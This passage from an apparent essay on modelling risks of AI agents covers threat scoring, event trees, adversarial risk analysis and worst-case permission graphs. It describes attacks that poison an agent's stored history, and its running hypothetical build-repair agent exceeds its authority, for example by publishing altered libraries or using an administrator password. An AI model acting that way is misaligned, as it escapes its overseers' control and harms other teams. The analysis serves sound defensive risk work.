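Once she has a list, the modeller has to rank it. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI* (a different paper from Narajala and Narayan's, despite the title), did this for a working prototype in August 2025. They built an agent that watches a computer network, uses a language model to reason about unusual traffic, and adjusts its own monitoring. They listed ten threats to it, assigned each to MAESTRO's layers, and calculated a risk score:

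*R* = *P* × *I* × *E*

*P* is the threat's likelihood, *I* its impact and *E* its exploitability, meaning how easily an adversary could carry it out. Each is rated 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high), so the score runs from 1 to 27. Resource exhaustion, in which somebody overloads the agent, scored 27. Three threats scored 18, including manipulation of the model's step-by-step reasoning, and four scored 12. Manipulation of the agent's goals and poisoning of its stored knowledge scored lowest, at 9 each.

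They then staged two attacks. In the first, they replayed recorded denial-of-service traffic at 10,000 packets a second. The agent's dashboard normally updated every seven or eight seconds. The paper is inconsistent about how much this delay grew, giving more than 13 seconds in one passage and a roughly thirteenfold increase in another. In the second attack, they wrote 20 false reports of severe attacks into the file where the agent kept its history. The agent responded by recording traffic for much longer than usual (they give 34 seconds as an example of a reasonable time), and the very large recordings slowed its detection and used up memory and processing power.

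The second result is hard to reconcile with the scores. Zambare and colleagues had rated the poisoning of stored knowledge low for exploitability, which put it in joint last place, but after the test they described it as a low-effort, high-impact attack. With a high rating for exploitability, it would have scored 27 and come joint first. Perhaps the low rating reflects the difficulty of reaching the file and "low-effort" describes the attack once someone has access, but they don't explain. They also assign four of the ten threats one primary layer at first and a different one when scoring them.

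Multiplying the scores makes the problem worse, because "high" is not three times "low" in any measurable sense. If "low" means a likelihood of 1 in 1,000 and "high" means 1 in 10, the real ratio is 100, but the ratio between the scores is 3. Shostack made much the same complaint about DREAD.

Zambare and colleagues conclude that their findings verify MAESTRO's value for mapping threats in operation. The tests show that two of the listed attacks work on this agent. But those attacks are denial of service and tampering, which are both STRIDE categories, so an analyst using STRIDE had good reason to look for them. The agent also did no harm in either case until somebody attacked it.

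A fair test would have one group of analysts use STRIDE and another use MAESTRO on the same agent, then compare the threats each group found with what the agent and its attackers later did. Neither Huang nor Zambare and colleagues report such a comparison, so the claim that the newer catalogues find more threats than STRIDE rests on the judgement of the people who wrote them. The claim may well be right about attacks on memory and on trust between agents, where the newer lists are much more specific. There is less reason to believe it about harm that an agent causes unprompted.

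### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

All of these catalogues require somebody to think of the threat in advance. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a way to score each action just before the agent takes it, which in principle could reach an action that nobody had listed. A language model reads the proposed action and its context and scores the risk from 0 to 1 along several dimensions, such as consent, privacy and reversibility. It calls on a person when it is unsure. Let *s*(*c*, *d*) be the score on dimension *d* in context *c*. Let *p*(*c* | *d*) be the weight of that context, with the weights for each dimension adding up to 1, and let *u*(*d*) be the weight of the dimension itself. If *U* is the sum of the dimension weights, the overall score is

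γ = (100 / *U*) · Σ_d *u*(*d*) · Σ_c *p*(*c* | *d*) · *s*(*c*, *d*)

With the paper's sample cut-offs, the software automatically approves an action that scores below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers the action to a person above 60. In the paper's one worked example, an agent is about to submit a sign-up form containing personal data. The action scores 0.80 on consent, 0.72 on autonomy and 0.55 on reversibility, and 58 overall, so the agent pauses, asks the user to confirm the email address, and verifies the user's identity.

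The score of 58 is a weighted average of judgements, mostly a language model's, and Satta Chiris and Mishra don't compare the score with what happened after real actions. It isn't the probability that a sign-up will go wrong, and it doesn't mean that this sign-up is twice as dangerous as an action that scores 29.

An average can also hide a single high score. Suppose the build-repair agent proposes to publish its corrected library, and the software scores the action 0.2 for consent, 0.2 for autonomy, 0.1 for reversibility, 0 for privacy and 0.9 for cascading impact. With equal weights, the overall score is 28 out of 100, low enough for automatic approval. To catch such cases, the authors added a measure of how unevenly the risk is spread. The publication would score about 64 out of 100 on this measure. They recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high, although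 their sample cut-offs use only the average.

The scoring model's input also has to include the fact that forty projects install new versions automatically. Otherwise the model has no basis for scoring cascading impact at 0.9. Someone also has to decide when to run the model. In the sign-up example, it runs before any step that submits personal data or creates an account, and that rule is already a list of the kinds of action worth checking.

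### Why failure rates don't carry over

Engineers in other industries assign numerical probabilities to rare accidents. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates how likely each event is and how severe the outcome would be. According to Wisakanto and colleagues, PRA became prominent in the American space programme during Apollo. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the probability of event sequences that damage a reactor's core, and some aviation requirements limit the probability of catastrophic failure to less than one in a billion per flight hour.

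Analysts calculate such small probabilities by combining larger ones. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and analysts can work this out without observing thousands of emergencies. The calculation requires a diagram of the parts, a failure rate for each, and some confidence that the parts will keep behaving as they did when they were measured.

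Wisakanto and colleagues explain that nobody can easily divide a modern AI system's neural network into smaller mechanisms that each have a failure rate. Developers also change the system's behaviour with further training and new releases, so last year's rate may not apply to this year's model. Because the system can also find failure paths that analysts haven't diagrammed, the researchers compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

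No part fails in the case of the repaired library, so multiplying the components' failure rates would give a very small number unrelated to the risk. Wisakanto and colleagues call this a competence-based hazard, because the system succeeds at something people don't want. They contrast it with incompetence-based hazards, where the system tries to do what people want and fails. They expect competence-based hazards to cause larger harms and to be harder to foresee, because ordinary tests are designed to find tasks the system gets wrong.

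### Aspects, pathways and bands

Their adaptation of PRA starts with the system's aspects instead of its parts, and groups them into four broad categories: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge (what it knows), affordances (its surroundings and the means of acting they give it) and impact domains (the people, institutions and environments it could harm). A five-level hierarchy runs from these categories down to individual hazards. The hazards at the bottom are illustrations, and assessors are expected to add those that suit their own system.

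To find more hazards, assessors take one aspect at a time, hold the rest fixed, and ask what would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level for the system. For example, one affordance of the build-repair agent is its registry credential, which at its fullest plausible use would let the agent publish a new version of any library in the company. Assessors also look at aspects in pairs. The ability to repair other people's code, combined with the ability to publish it, creates a possibility that neither creates alone. These two exercises would have given a modeller a good chance of finding the missed case, probably a better chance than a list of attacks would have.

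The next step is to trace a causal pathway from an aspect of the system to a harm. Working forwards, an assessor might write:

publishing credential → agent publishes a changed library → forty projects install it → their builds fail → the teams lose a day's work

To work backwards, she starts with the harm, such as forty teams being unable to release software on the same morning, and asks what would have to happen first. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working in both directions. Working backwards suits an unpredictable agent for the same reason that a list of outcomes does. She also notes how the harm changes along each pathway. A small mistake can multiply or build up, and in this case automatic installation spreads one team's problem to all the others.

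The assessor then places the likelihood and severity of each pathway in a band, typically an order of magnitude wide. She may be able to defend an estimate that an event happens in 0.1% to 1% of runs, even if she has no grounds for saying 0.4%. Reference tables with concrete examples at each level help assessors use the bands consistently.

Finally, she records the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. An entry might read, "Other projects install new versions automatically. Source: registry settings, checked in March." If the settings change, or the company moves the agent to a newer model, a colleague can see which estimates to revisit. The method then combines the results into a report card for the decision-maker. The estimates may still be wrong, but other people can find the weak step and argue about it.

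Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that they traded depth for breadth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They also consider much larger harms, such as power grid failures, than a morning's disruption to forty software teams, so a company would have to write its own severity scale.

### An event tree for the build-repair agent

Wisakanto and colleagues list event trees among the tools for tracing pathways forwards. An event tree starts with an event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible, with a probability on every branch. The build-repair agent's tree might start with its runs over a year and follow the blocked ones, in which the agent can't get the build to pass by the authorised routes it has tried. All the inputs here are invented.

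| Step | Fraction | Lower estimate per year | Higher estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Something blocks the agent | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The blocked agent takes an out-of-scope action | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 | 10 |
| The action causes harm | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The expected number of harmful events in a year is therefore somewhere between

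10,000 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.01

and

10,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1

The estimate ranges from one harmful event a century to one a year, because combining two steps that are each uncertain by a factor of ten gives a result uncertain by a factor of 100. If a harmful event could cost anything from £10,000 to £100,000, the expected yearly loss lies between £100 and £100,000. The extremes require the assessor to be wrong in the same direction at each step. This is plausible because someone who is too optimistic about how often the agent oversteps is probably too optimistic about the consequences as well.

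Even so, the tree is useful. If the team makes its internal services more reliable and halves the number of blocked runs, both the high and low estimates of the final result halve, whoever is right about the other steps. The team can also use the tree to decide what to measure. For example, it could stage 1,000 runs in which something blocks the agent. If the higher estimate is right, it should see about ten out-of-scope actions and would almost certainly see at least one. If the lower estimate is right, it should see about one, with about a 37% chance of seeing none. Seeing none would therefore nearly rule out the higher estimate, provided that the agent behaves the same way in staged runs as in real ones.

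The fractions are conditional. The third row needs the rate of out-of-scope actions among blocked runs, not among all runs, and the fourth needs the rate of harm among those particular actions. It is easy to go wrong here when one cause affects several steps. Suppose that half of the 1,000 blocked runs involve a faulty shared library, where the agent oversteps 1 time in 100 and does harm in 1 of 10 of those cases. In the other half a service is down, and the agent oversteps 1 time in 1,000 and does harm in 1 of 100. The expected number of harmful events is then

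500 × 1/100 × 1/10 + 500 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 0.505

An assessor who averaged the two rates at each step would get 1,000 × 0.0055 × 0.055, or about 0.30, because averaging leaves out the fact that the agent oversteps most often in the situations where overstepping does the most harm.

A Bayesian network keeps track of such connections. The analyst draws each uncertain fact as a point, draws arrows from causes to effects, and gives every point a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. The reason for the block would have arrows to both the out-of-scope action and the harm. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest these networks for groups of pathways that share events, and Narajala and Narayan mention Bayesian risk models as a topic for later research. Because there is no long record of failures, experts have to estimate many of the probabilities, and each added arrow requires more estimates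 from the same people.

The tree and the network also assign a fixed probability to the agent's choice, although the agent may choose differently once the team adds a control. Both contain only the branches that their author drew. This tree leaves out the 9,000 runs in which the agent isn't blocked, because its author reasonably assumed that an agent with an authorised way forward will take it. But the agent that repaired the shared library wasn't blocked, and it fixed the library when it could have worked around the fault in the project's own code. If that happens in 1 in 10,000 unblocked runs and does harm in 1 in 10 of those cases, it adds 0.09 harmful events a year, nine times the tree's lower estimate. The tree does cover the stand-in service on a public website, because an outage had blocked the agent, but it would count one harmful event even if every developer who ran the tests for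 the next six months sent company data to a public address.

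## Decision theory: modelling the agent as something that chooses

The event tree assigned a blocked agent the same chance of overstepping whatever the team did about it. Terrorism analysts argued over such fixed estimates around 2010, because terrorists can look at the defences before they act. One answer is to predict an adversary's choice from what it wants and believes, and an analyst can try the same with an AI agent that means no harm.

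### When the threat reacts to the defence

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began applying probabilistic risk assessment, a method from engineering, to terrorism. Experts judged the probability of an attack, the probability that it would succeed, and its consequences, and analysts multiplied the three. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, may use the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he carries out the middle one. The top two now have a probability of zero because the experts ranked them highest. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might attempt whatever the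 defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has 60%. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. The attacker wants to succeed, so an analyst predicts plan B with certainty and puts the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance he learns that it will, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he falls back on A, which works 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are then:

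- B protected heavily: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- both protected lightly: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The right defence therefore depends on what the attacker can find out. The probability that he attacks A is 0 if he can't learn anything useful, 0.4 if he can investigate only B, and 0.3 if he can investigate both and prefers A when both would work. If the defender doesn't know which case applies, she has no single correct probability.

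Past attack records can also mislead a defender. In Brown and Cox's invented data, type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 91% of their B attacks and 50% of their A attacks, and ordinary attackers in 10% and 5%. Yet the overall success rate is 46% for A and only 11% for B, because nearly all the elite attackers' attacks were of type A. A defender who relied on the overall rates and gave A extra protection would push both groups towards B.

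The build-repair agent has no reason to outwit its team's risk ranking, and will probably never see it. But it does investigate before it acts. It can check whether its credential permits publishing, or whether a service will be down for a minute or a day, and the modeller has to state her probability without knowing what it will find. She could also misread its logs in the same way as the attack records. If the agent publishes libraries only when every other option looks hopeless, publishing will have a poor success rate in the logs, even if it works better than the alternatives on each kind of fault.

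Brown and Cox's objection is narrower than it sounds, because they use probabilities themselves to reach the figure of 576,000. An analyst who had thought about the attacker's research would have given B a probability of 0.6 and made the right choice. Barry Ezell and his colleagues had argued, in the article Brown and Cox were answering, that all probabilities, including those for terrorism, depend on the analyst's state of knowledge. Brown and Cox replied that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. That seems right for an analyst who settles on one number by intuition, but it is less convincing for one who spells out the different things an attacker might know and how he would act on each.

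### Equilibrium and its costs

Game theory derives an opponent's choice from their interests. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Security researchers mostly use Stackelberg security games, in which the defender moves first by committing to a randomised plan for guarding targets. The attacker learns the plan by watching, then picks the target that suits them best.

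*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can protect one target at a time.

| Target | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Share of the time guarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | −4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | −5 | 10 | 2/3 |

The attacker's expected payoff at target 4 is 2/3 × (−5) + 1/3 × 10 = 0, and it is also zero at each of the others. If the defender moved some of her cover away from target 4, he would attack it. She does care which target he chooses, since she loses 0.5 on average if he attacks target 1 and about 4.7 if he attacks target 4. The usual solution assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour. This assumption is fairly reasonable, because she can give him a reason to prefer target 1 by guarding it very slightly less.

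Los Angeles airport has used such a game to randomise its road checkpoints since 2007, and the US air marshals have used one for their schedules since 2009. But the method requires the defender to know the attacker's payoffs, which Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, list among the drawbacks of game theory. The standard theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that the players know one another's beliefs and know that the others know them. It also assumes that the opponent calculates perfectly. Because it assumes he will do as much damage as he can, it tends to recommend expensive protection. Some games have several equilibria, and each player may follow a different one. Banks and colleagues concede that none of these criticisms is decisive, and game theorists have worked on all of them.

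For the build-repair agent, the payoffs are the main difficulty, because nobody has a table of what it gains from publishing a library. It also isn't the team's opponent, since both are working to get the build to pass. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) points out that classical models also assume each player knows all of its own possible actions. The build-repair agent may not consider publishing until it happens to see what its credential allows.

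### Choosers who make mistakes

Quantal response relaxes the assumption of perfect calculation. The chooser usually picks the better option but sometimes picks a worse one, and does so more often when the difference is small. In its most common form, if *U*(*a*) is the value of action *a* to the chooser,

P(*a*) = exp(λ*U*(*a*)) / Σ_b exp(λ*U*(*b*))

where the sum covers every available action *b*, and λ measures how precisely the chooser responds to value. Suppose staying within its authority is worth 0.5 to the build-repair agent and going out of scope is worth 0.4. A perfect maximiser never goes out of scope. With λ = 50, the agent does so about 0.7% of the time, with λ = 10 about 27%, and with λ = 0 it ignores the values and does so half the time. A company with thousands of runs would care a great deal about the difference between never and 0.7%.

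Sinha and colleagues describe a model for security games in which the probability of attacking a target rises with its attractiveness and falls with how often the defender guards it. Researchers estimate the weight of each factor from people's behaviour. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues, 2015) studied how past success or failure affects an offender's later choices, and its extended model outperformed an earlier one of the same type. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues also objected that existing models learned from attackers' past actions without accounting for how attackers adapt.

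The formula has the same form as the one that turns a language model's scores into probabilities for the next piece of text, but the resemblance doesn't help much. The language model's scores are for pieces of text, while *U* is the value of an action's outcome, which the modeller still has to supply. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the agent's wording more predictable without necessarily making the agent better at achieving its goals.

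### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) lets the analyst be unsure about *U*. As Banks and colleagues describe it, she takes one side only, places probabilities on everything she doesn't know about the other side, and then chooses the action she expects to be best for her own. She needn't find an equilibrium or assume that each side knows what the other thinks and wants.

Let *d* be the control the team chooses, *a* the agent's action and *s* the outcome. The team's utility *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*) rates each combination. The expected utility of a control is

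EU(*d*) = Σ_a P(*a* | *d*) · Σ_s P(*s* | *d*, *a*) · *u*(*d*, *a*, *s*)

and the team chooses the *d* for which this is highest. Conventional risk analysis can supply P(*s* | *d*, *a*), the chance of each outcome given the control and the action. The hard part is P(*a* | *d*), the chance of each action given the control.

To estimate P(*a* | *d*), the modeller looks at the problem from the agent's position. If she knew what the agent valued and what it believed each action would lead to, she could calculate its best action. She doesn't know, so she writes down a probability distribution for its utilities and another for its beliefs. For each control she is considering, a computer then repeats three steps:

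1. Draw one set of utilities and one set of beliefs from her distributions.
2. Find the action with the highest expected utility for an agent that had them.
3. Record that action.

If the computer does this *K* times, her estimate is

P(*a* | *d*) ≈ (number of draws in which *a* came out best) / *K*

Each simulated agent chooses without any randomness, and the results vary because the modeller is uncertain about the agent. A 0.4 probability of overstepping can therefore describe an agent that either always oversteps or never does, when the modeller can't tell which. It doesn't have to mean that the agent oversteps in 40% of its runs.

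Adversarial risk analysis distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is about the outcome once both sides have acted, such as whether a library the agent publishes breaks anybody's build. Epistemic uncertainty is about the agent's utilities, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the agent decides. It may maximise expected utility, copy what programmers usually do, or choose at random. The randomness in an agent's sampling therefore counts as concept uncertainty, although it sounds aleatory. An analyst can deal with concept uncertainty by assigning a probability to each way of deciding and averaging the resulting predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

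### The blocked agent, worked through

Suppose something has blocked the build-repair agent. It can stay in scope, where it has a chance *q* of getting the build to pass, or go out of scope, where its chance is 0.9. The modeller doesn't know *q* and considers every value from 0.2 to 0.8 equally likely. She also doesn't know *c*, the agent's aversion to exceeding its authority, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She measures *c* on the same scale as the chance of success, so an agent with *c* = 1 wouldn't exceed its authority even to turn certain failure into certain success.

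Staying in scope is worth *q* to the agent, and going out of scope is worth 0.9 − *c*. It therefore oversteps when

*c* < 0.9 − *q*

The chance of this is 0.7 when *q* is 0.2 and 0.1 when *q* is 0.8. Averaged over all values of *q*, it is 0.40. This is far above the rates in the event tree, but it is only her belief before she has seen any runs.

If the team restricts the agent's access so that its chance of success out of scope falls from 0.9 to 0.3, overstepping can appeal to the agent only if *q* is below 0.3, which has a probability of 1/6. Even then, *c* has to be very small, which has an average probability of 0.05. The probability of overstepping therefore falls to 1/6 × 0.05, or about 0.008.

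All this assumes a maximiser. Suppose she gives a 20% chance to an agent that doesn't maximise anything and picks either course at random:

| How the agent decides | Full access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| It maximises expected utility | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| It picks at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% chance of the maximiser, 20% of the random chooser | 0.42 | 0.107 |

Of the 0.107 that remains under restricted access, 0.100 comes from the random chooser. Better estimates of *q* and *c* would hardly change the result, so she should find out how the agent decides. This may take little work. If the team stages ten blocked runs with restricted access and the agent stays in scope every time, the probability that it is a random chooser drops from 20% to roughly 1 in 4,000. An agent that follows an odd habit only in certain situations would be much harder to rule out.

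Suppose an out-of-scope action costs the company £1,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The expected loss per blocked run is 0.42 × 0.9 × £1,000 = £378 with full access and 0.107 × 0.3 × £1,000 = £32 with restricted access. The restriction is worth having if it costs less than £346 per blocked run in delays and unrepaired builds. An analyst who kept the probability of overstepping at 0.42 would estimate the loss under restriction at £126 and the saving at £252, so she would wrongly reject a restriction that cost £300.

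A fixed probability can also make a control look more effective than it is. Suppose the team restricts the registry credential, but the build server holds an administrator's password that would get the build to pass 85% of the time. The maximiser switches to the password, and its probability of overstepping falls only from 0.40 to 0.35.

An example with two actions and two unknowns can be solved by hand, but larger problems can require far more computation. In *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, El-Amine (2021) considered a defender and an attacker who divide resources among several targets, and counted about a million computations for two targets and about 10 quadrillion for five. El-Amine therefore developed an approximate method that concentrates computation on the most promising defences.

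### What each side expects of the other

In that example the agent can see the restriction before it acts. If it can't see a control, its choice may depend on what it expects the team to do, and the team's choice may depend on what the team thinks the agent expects. Level-*k* reasoning limits this regress by assuming that people think only a certain number of steps ahead.

Suppose the team has time each night to review either new library versions or changes to shared settings, but not both. A level-0 agent doesn't think about reviewers and usually publishes a library. A level-1 team expects that and reviews libraries. A level-2 agent expects the team to review libraries and changes the settings instead, and a level-3 team reviews the settings.

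Each extra level requires the modeller to guess more, first about what the agent thinks the team values and then about what it thinks the team thinks about the agent. Banks and colleagues suggest stopping when the analyst runs out of information and using a neutral distribution for the rest. They also note that people rarely go beyond level 2 except in highly structured games such as chess, but there is no particular reason for this to hold for language models. Level 0 is a sensible starting point for the build-repair agent, because an agent that thinks publishing is part of its job has no reason to avoid reviewers.

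### An insider and a sociable robot

The build-repair agent resembles an employee with legitimate access. *Insider threat modeling* (Joshi, Rios and Rios, 2019) applies ARA to malicious employees. In its example, an organisation chooses between software that detects unusual activity, security training, and random audits. The insider then launches a small, medium or large attack, which succeeds or fails, and the organisation may or may not catch him. Finally, the organisation decides whether to upgrade its defences.

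They first had the organisation guess directly how the insider would respond to each defence. It gave a probability of 0.80 to a small attack under the detection software and 0.05 to a large one. With these guesses, training was the best choice, with an expected utility of −7.6 against −9.9 for the software. They then put distributions on the insider's utilities and beliefs, drew 1,000 samples and solved his decision problem for each. The probability of a large attack under the software rose to 0.84. The software's expected utility rose to 8.8 and training's fell to about −10.7, so the recommendation changed from training to the software.

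All the inputs are invented, so the reversal can't show that the ARA prediction is more accurate. The inputs can also make the insider better off when his attack fails. Joshi and colleagues intend him to prefer success, but they also have him expect the organisation to leave its defences unchanged after a failed attack, and they give him a large reward when it does. With the detection software in place, their average figures give him a little over 80 points for a small attack that fails and gets him caught, but about 34 for a small attack that succeeds and gets him caught. He favours large attacks because they are the most likely to fail. The organisation's utilities don't depend on the size of an attack, so it also does better when he attempts a large one. Each input looks reasonable alone, and the problem appears only when they are multiplied together. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that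 ARA still needs a way to check how far its results depend on such inputs.

ARA has also gone into autonomous agents themselves. Esteban and Insua (2013), in *Designing Autonomous Social Agents under the Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework*, start from a model that runs on a small social robot. The robot forecasts what a person will do next by averaging two predictions, one from the person's own recent habits and one from how people react to the robot's actions:

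P(next action) = *w* · P(next action | recent habits) + (1 − *w*) · P(next action | what the robot just did)

Here *w* is the robot's confidence in the habit model. The robot then picks the action that best serves five objectives, including staying charged and being accepted. The paper extends this to several robots and children, for instance when three robots compete to be the third player in a game of Simon Says. *Supporting an Autonomous Social Agent Within a Competitive Environment* (Esteban and Insua, 2014) also treats competition and again offers a conceptual solution. In both papers the robot does the forecasting, whereas a risk analyst needs to forecast what the robot will do. That would be easy with this robot, because its designers wrote its objectives and their weights into the program.

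### Does a language model have preferences to model?

Nobody wrote a utility function for the language model inside the build-repair agent, and its training may not have produced one. Finding a function that fits the agent's past behaviour doesn't show that it has one, because a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else fits any record perfectly but predicts nothing. A utility function is useful only if the modeller can estimate it in some situations and use it to predict choices in others, especially after the actions' likely outcomes have changed.

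An agent is goal-directed to the extent that it changes its actions in this way to keep serving the same end. ARA assumes that its maximiser is goal-directed, and the worked example suggests a test for this. If the chance that an out-of-scope action succeeds is cut from 0.9 to 0.3, the maximiser should almost stop overstepping. But an agent that repairs faulty libraries out of habit, because programmers do so in the text it learned from, would keep trying to publish with a credential that no longer works well.

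Experiments with gambles give the assumption some support. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure sum of 5 to 15 tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure sum it treats as equal to the gamble. A chooser who cares only about the average payoff has a certainty equivalent of 10, and a cautious chooser has a lower one. The estimate rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, presumably because the sure sums went up one token at a time. They conclude that newer models are steadier because they more often calculate expected values. Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was more cautious and, on the paper's own figures, its choices varied more when the researchers presented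 the question differently.

Many of the newest models also treated the gambles as plain arithmetic, and legal or moral constraints in the scenario made surprisingly little difference. If the build-repair agent were like that, its *c* would be close to zero. It would then overstep in every blocked run with full access and in one in six with restricted access, compared with the modeller's estimates of 0.40 and 0.008 for a maximiser. Her results therefore depend heavily on the distribution she chose for *c*. She had no evidence for that choice, and the gambles provide little. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that such choices may not predict what a model does as an agent, and they don't claim to have shown that the models have coherent utilities. They also tested only even odds, while safety often depends on small chances of extreme results.

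*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits utility functions to language models' choices between a risky and a safe option. It treats each choice as probabilistic, much as quantal response does. It tries nearly every form of utility function that economists use, from a straight line to the curves of prospect theory, which describes how people treat gains and losses differently. With so many forms, one will probably fit the choices fairly well, so a good fit is weak evidence of a stable preference. Accurately predicting new choices would be better evidence.

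An agent's choices also depend on both what it wants and what it believes, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The build-repair agent might publish a library because it doesn't mind exceeding its authority, or because it takes a working credential as permission. A written rule against publishing would correct the mistaken belief but might do nothing about the indifference. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tries to separate the two by dividing a decision into what the model observes, what it believes about the facts and the context, and the risk it takes. It then uses a statistical fit to estimate how strongly the model responds to the risk it perceives and how cautious or bold it tends to be. An agent's answers about its beliefs are easier to collect but may not match its actions, a problem that *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) addresses.

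Another option is to build the agent so that nobody has to infer its beliefs. *Belief at Risk* (2026) describes a framework for finance and other regulated fields in which a language model reads the evidence and gives a probability for each hidden state the world might be in. A separate statistical filter combines these probabilities over time into a belief that an auditor can inspect. Analysts can then calculate the distribution of losses from decisions made under those beliefs, including the rare large ones. This approach is better suited to a system that chooses among a few trades than to an agent with a shell, whose language model picks the next command itself.

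Nobody seems to have published a full ARA of a language-model agent yet. SOMMA's *COFUND postdoc on Machine Learning Adversarial Collective behavior in Bayesian agents*, an undated job notice, describes a project on interacting agents that is meant to include language models later. The project involves David Ríos Insua, one of ARA's founders.

Even if the agent's preferences were stable, the computer could compare only the actions the modeller had listed. In the worked example, she got round this by treating all out-of-scope actions as one, so she can estimate how tempting overstepping is to the agent without knowing which of them it would take.

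## Worst-case analysis: modelling what an agent could do

An analyst can also leave the agent's preferences out of the model. She assumes the agent may take any action its access permits, however pointless, and works out which harmful states it could bring about. If no sequence of permitted actions leads to a particular harm, she doesn't need to know what the agent wants or how it decides.

### Any permitted action may happen

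Computer scientists have two ways of modelling a choice. In a probabilistic choice, each action has a chance of happening. In a non-deterministic choice, any of the available actions may happen, and nobody assigns them chances. (People who call AI agents non-deterministic usually mean something looser, that the same input can lead to different actions.)

The difference is easy to see in the arithmetic. Let *s* be the state of the agent and its surroundings, and let *V*(*s*) be the probability of eventually reaching a harmful state from *s*, so that *V* is 1 in a harmful state. An analyst who knows the agent's policy π averages over its actions:

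*V*(*s*) = Σ_a π(*a* | *s*) · Σ_s′ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

An analyst who treats the choice as non-deterministic takes the worst action instead:

*V*max(*s*) = max_a Σ_s′ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*max(*s*′)

The made-up policy for the build-repair agent assigned a probability of 0.005 to repairing the shared library. If publishing the repair breaks another team's software 30% of the time, that choice adds 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 to the probability of harm. Worst-case analysis assumes the agent makes that choice, so the probability of harm is 0.3. If the agent can publish ten altered versions, each with an independent 30% chance of breaking something, the worst case rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This is an upper bound for any agent with the same access, however reckless.

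Often the analyst drops the environment's probabilities as well and asks only whether the agent could reach a harmful state. She starts with a set containing the initial state, adds every state that one permitted action or outside event could lead to from a state already in the set, and repeats this until there are no new states to add. If the final set doesn't include the harmful state, the agent can't reach it under any policy.

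A model checker is a program that does this search automatically. Given a description of the states and permitted steps, and a property such as "the registry never offers a library that the agent altered", it either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that violates it. In a worst-case model, the language model can choose any permitted action, so the checker follows all of them whenever it is the agent's turn.

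*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does the opposite. Its tool asks the language model for an action in each state and follows only that one. This can give a much less pessimistic answer, but the answer applies to one model and only to tasks where the choice depends on the current state alone. If the team switched to a newer model, somebody would have to run the check again, whereas a worst-case result would still stand. (Other researchers, including those behind *ProbGuard* (2025), keep the probabilities and learn them from recorded runs.)

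Worst-case analysis also works for a shell, even though the modeller can't list every command it accepts. She can list effects instead, such as "change any file this account can write to" and "send any file this account can read to any address this machine can reach". Her list may include effects that no real command could produce, which would cause false alarms. But if it covers everything the commands can do, she won't miss a harm because she failed to think of a command.

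### The build-repair agent's permission graph

Part of the build-repair agent's graph looks like this, with D and G as the harmful states:

| From | To | What makes the step possible |
|---|---|---|
| A: the build fails | B: the agent has an altered copy of the shared library | Permission to download libraries |
| B | C: the registry offers the altered library | Permission to publish |
| C | D: forty projects run the altered library | The second agent installs new versions |
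| A | E: a stand-in service runs on a public site | Permission to send data to the internet |
| E | F: the shared settings point to the stand-in | Permission to edit the shared settings |
| F | G: company data is on a public server | Developers run their tests |

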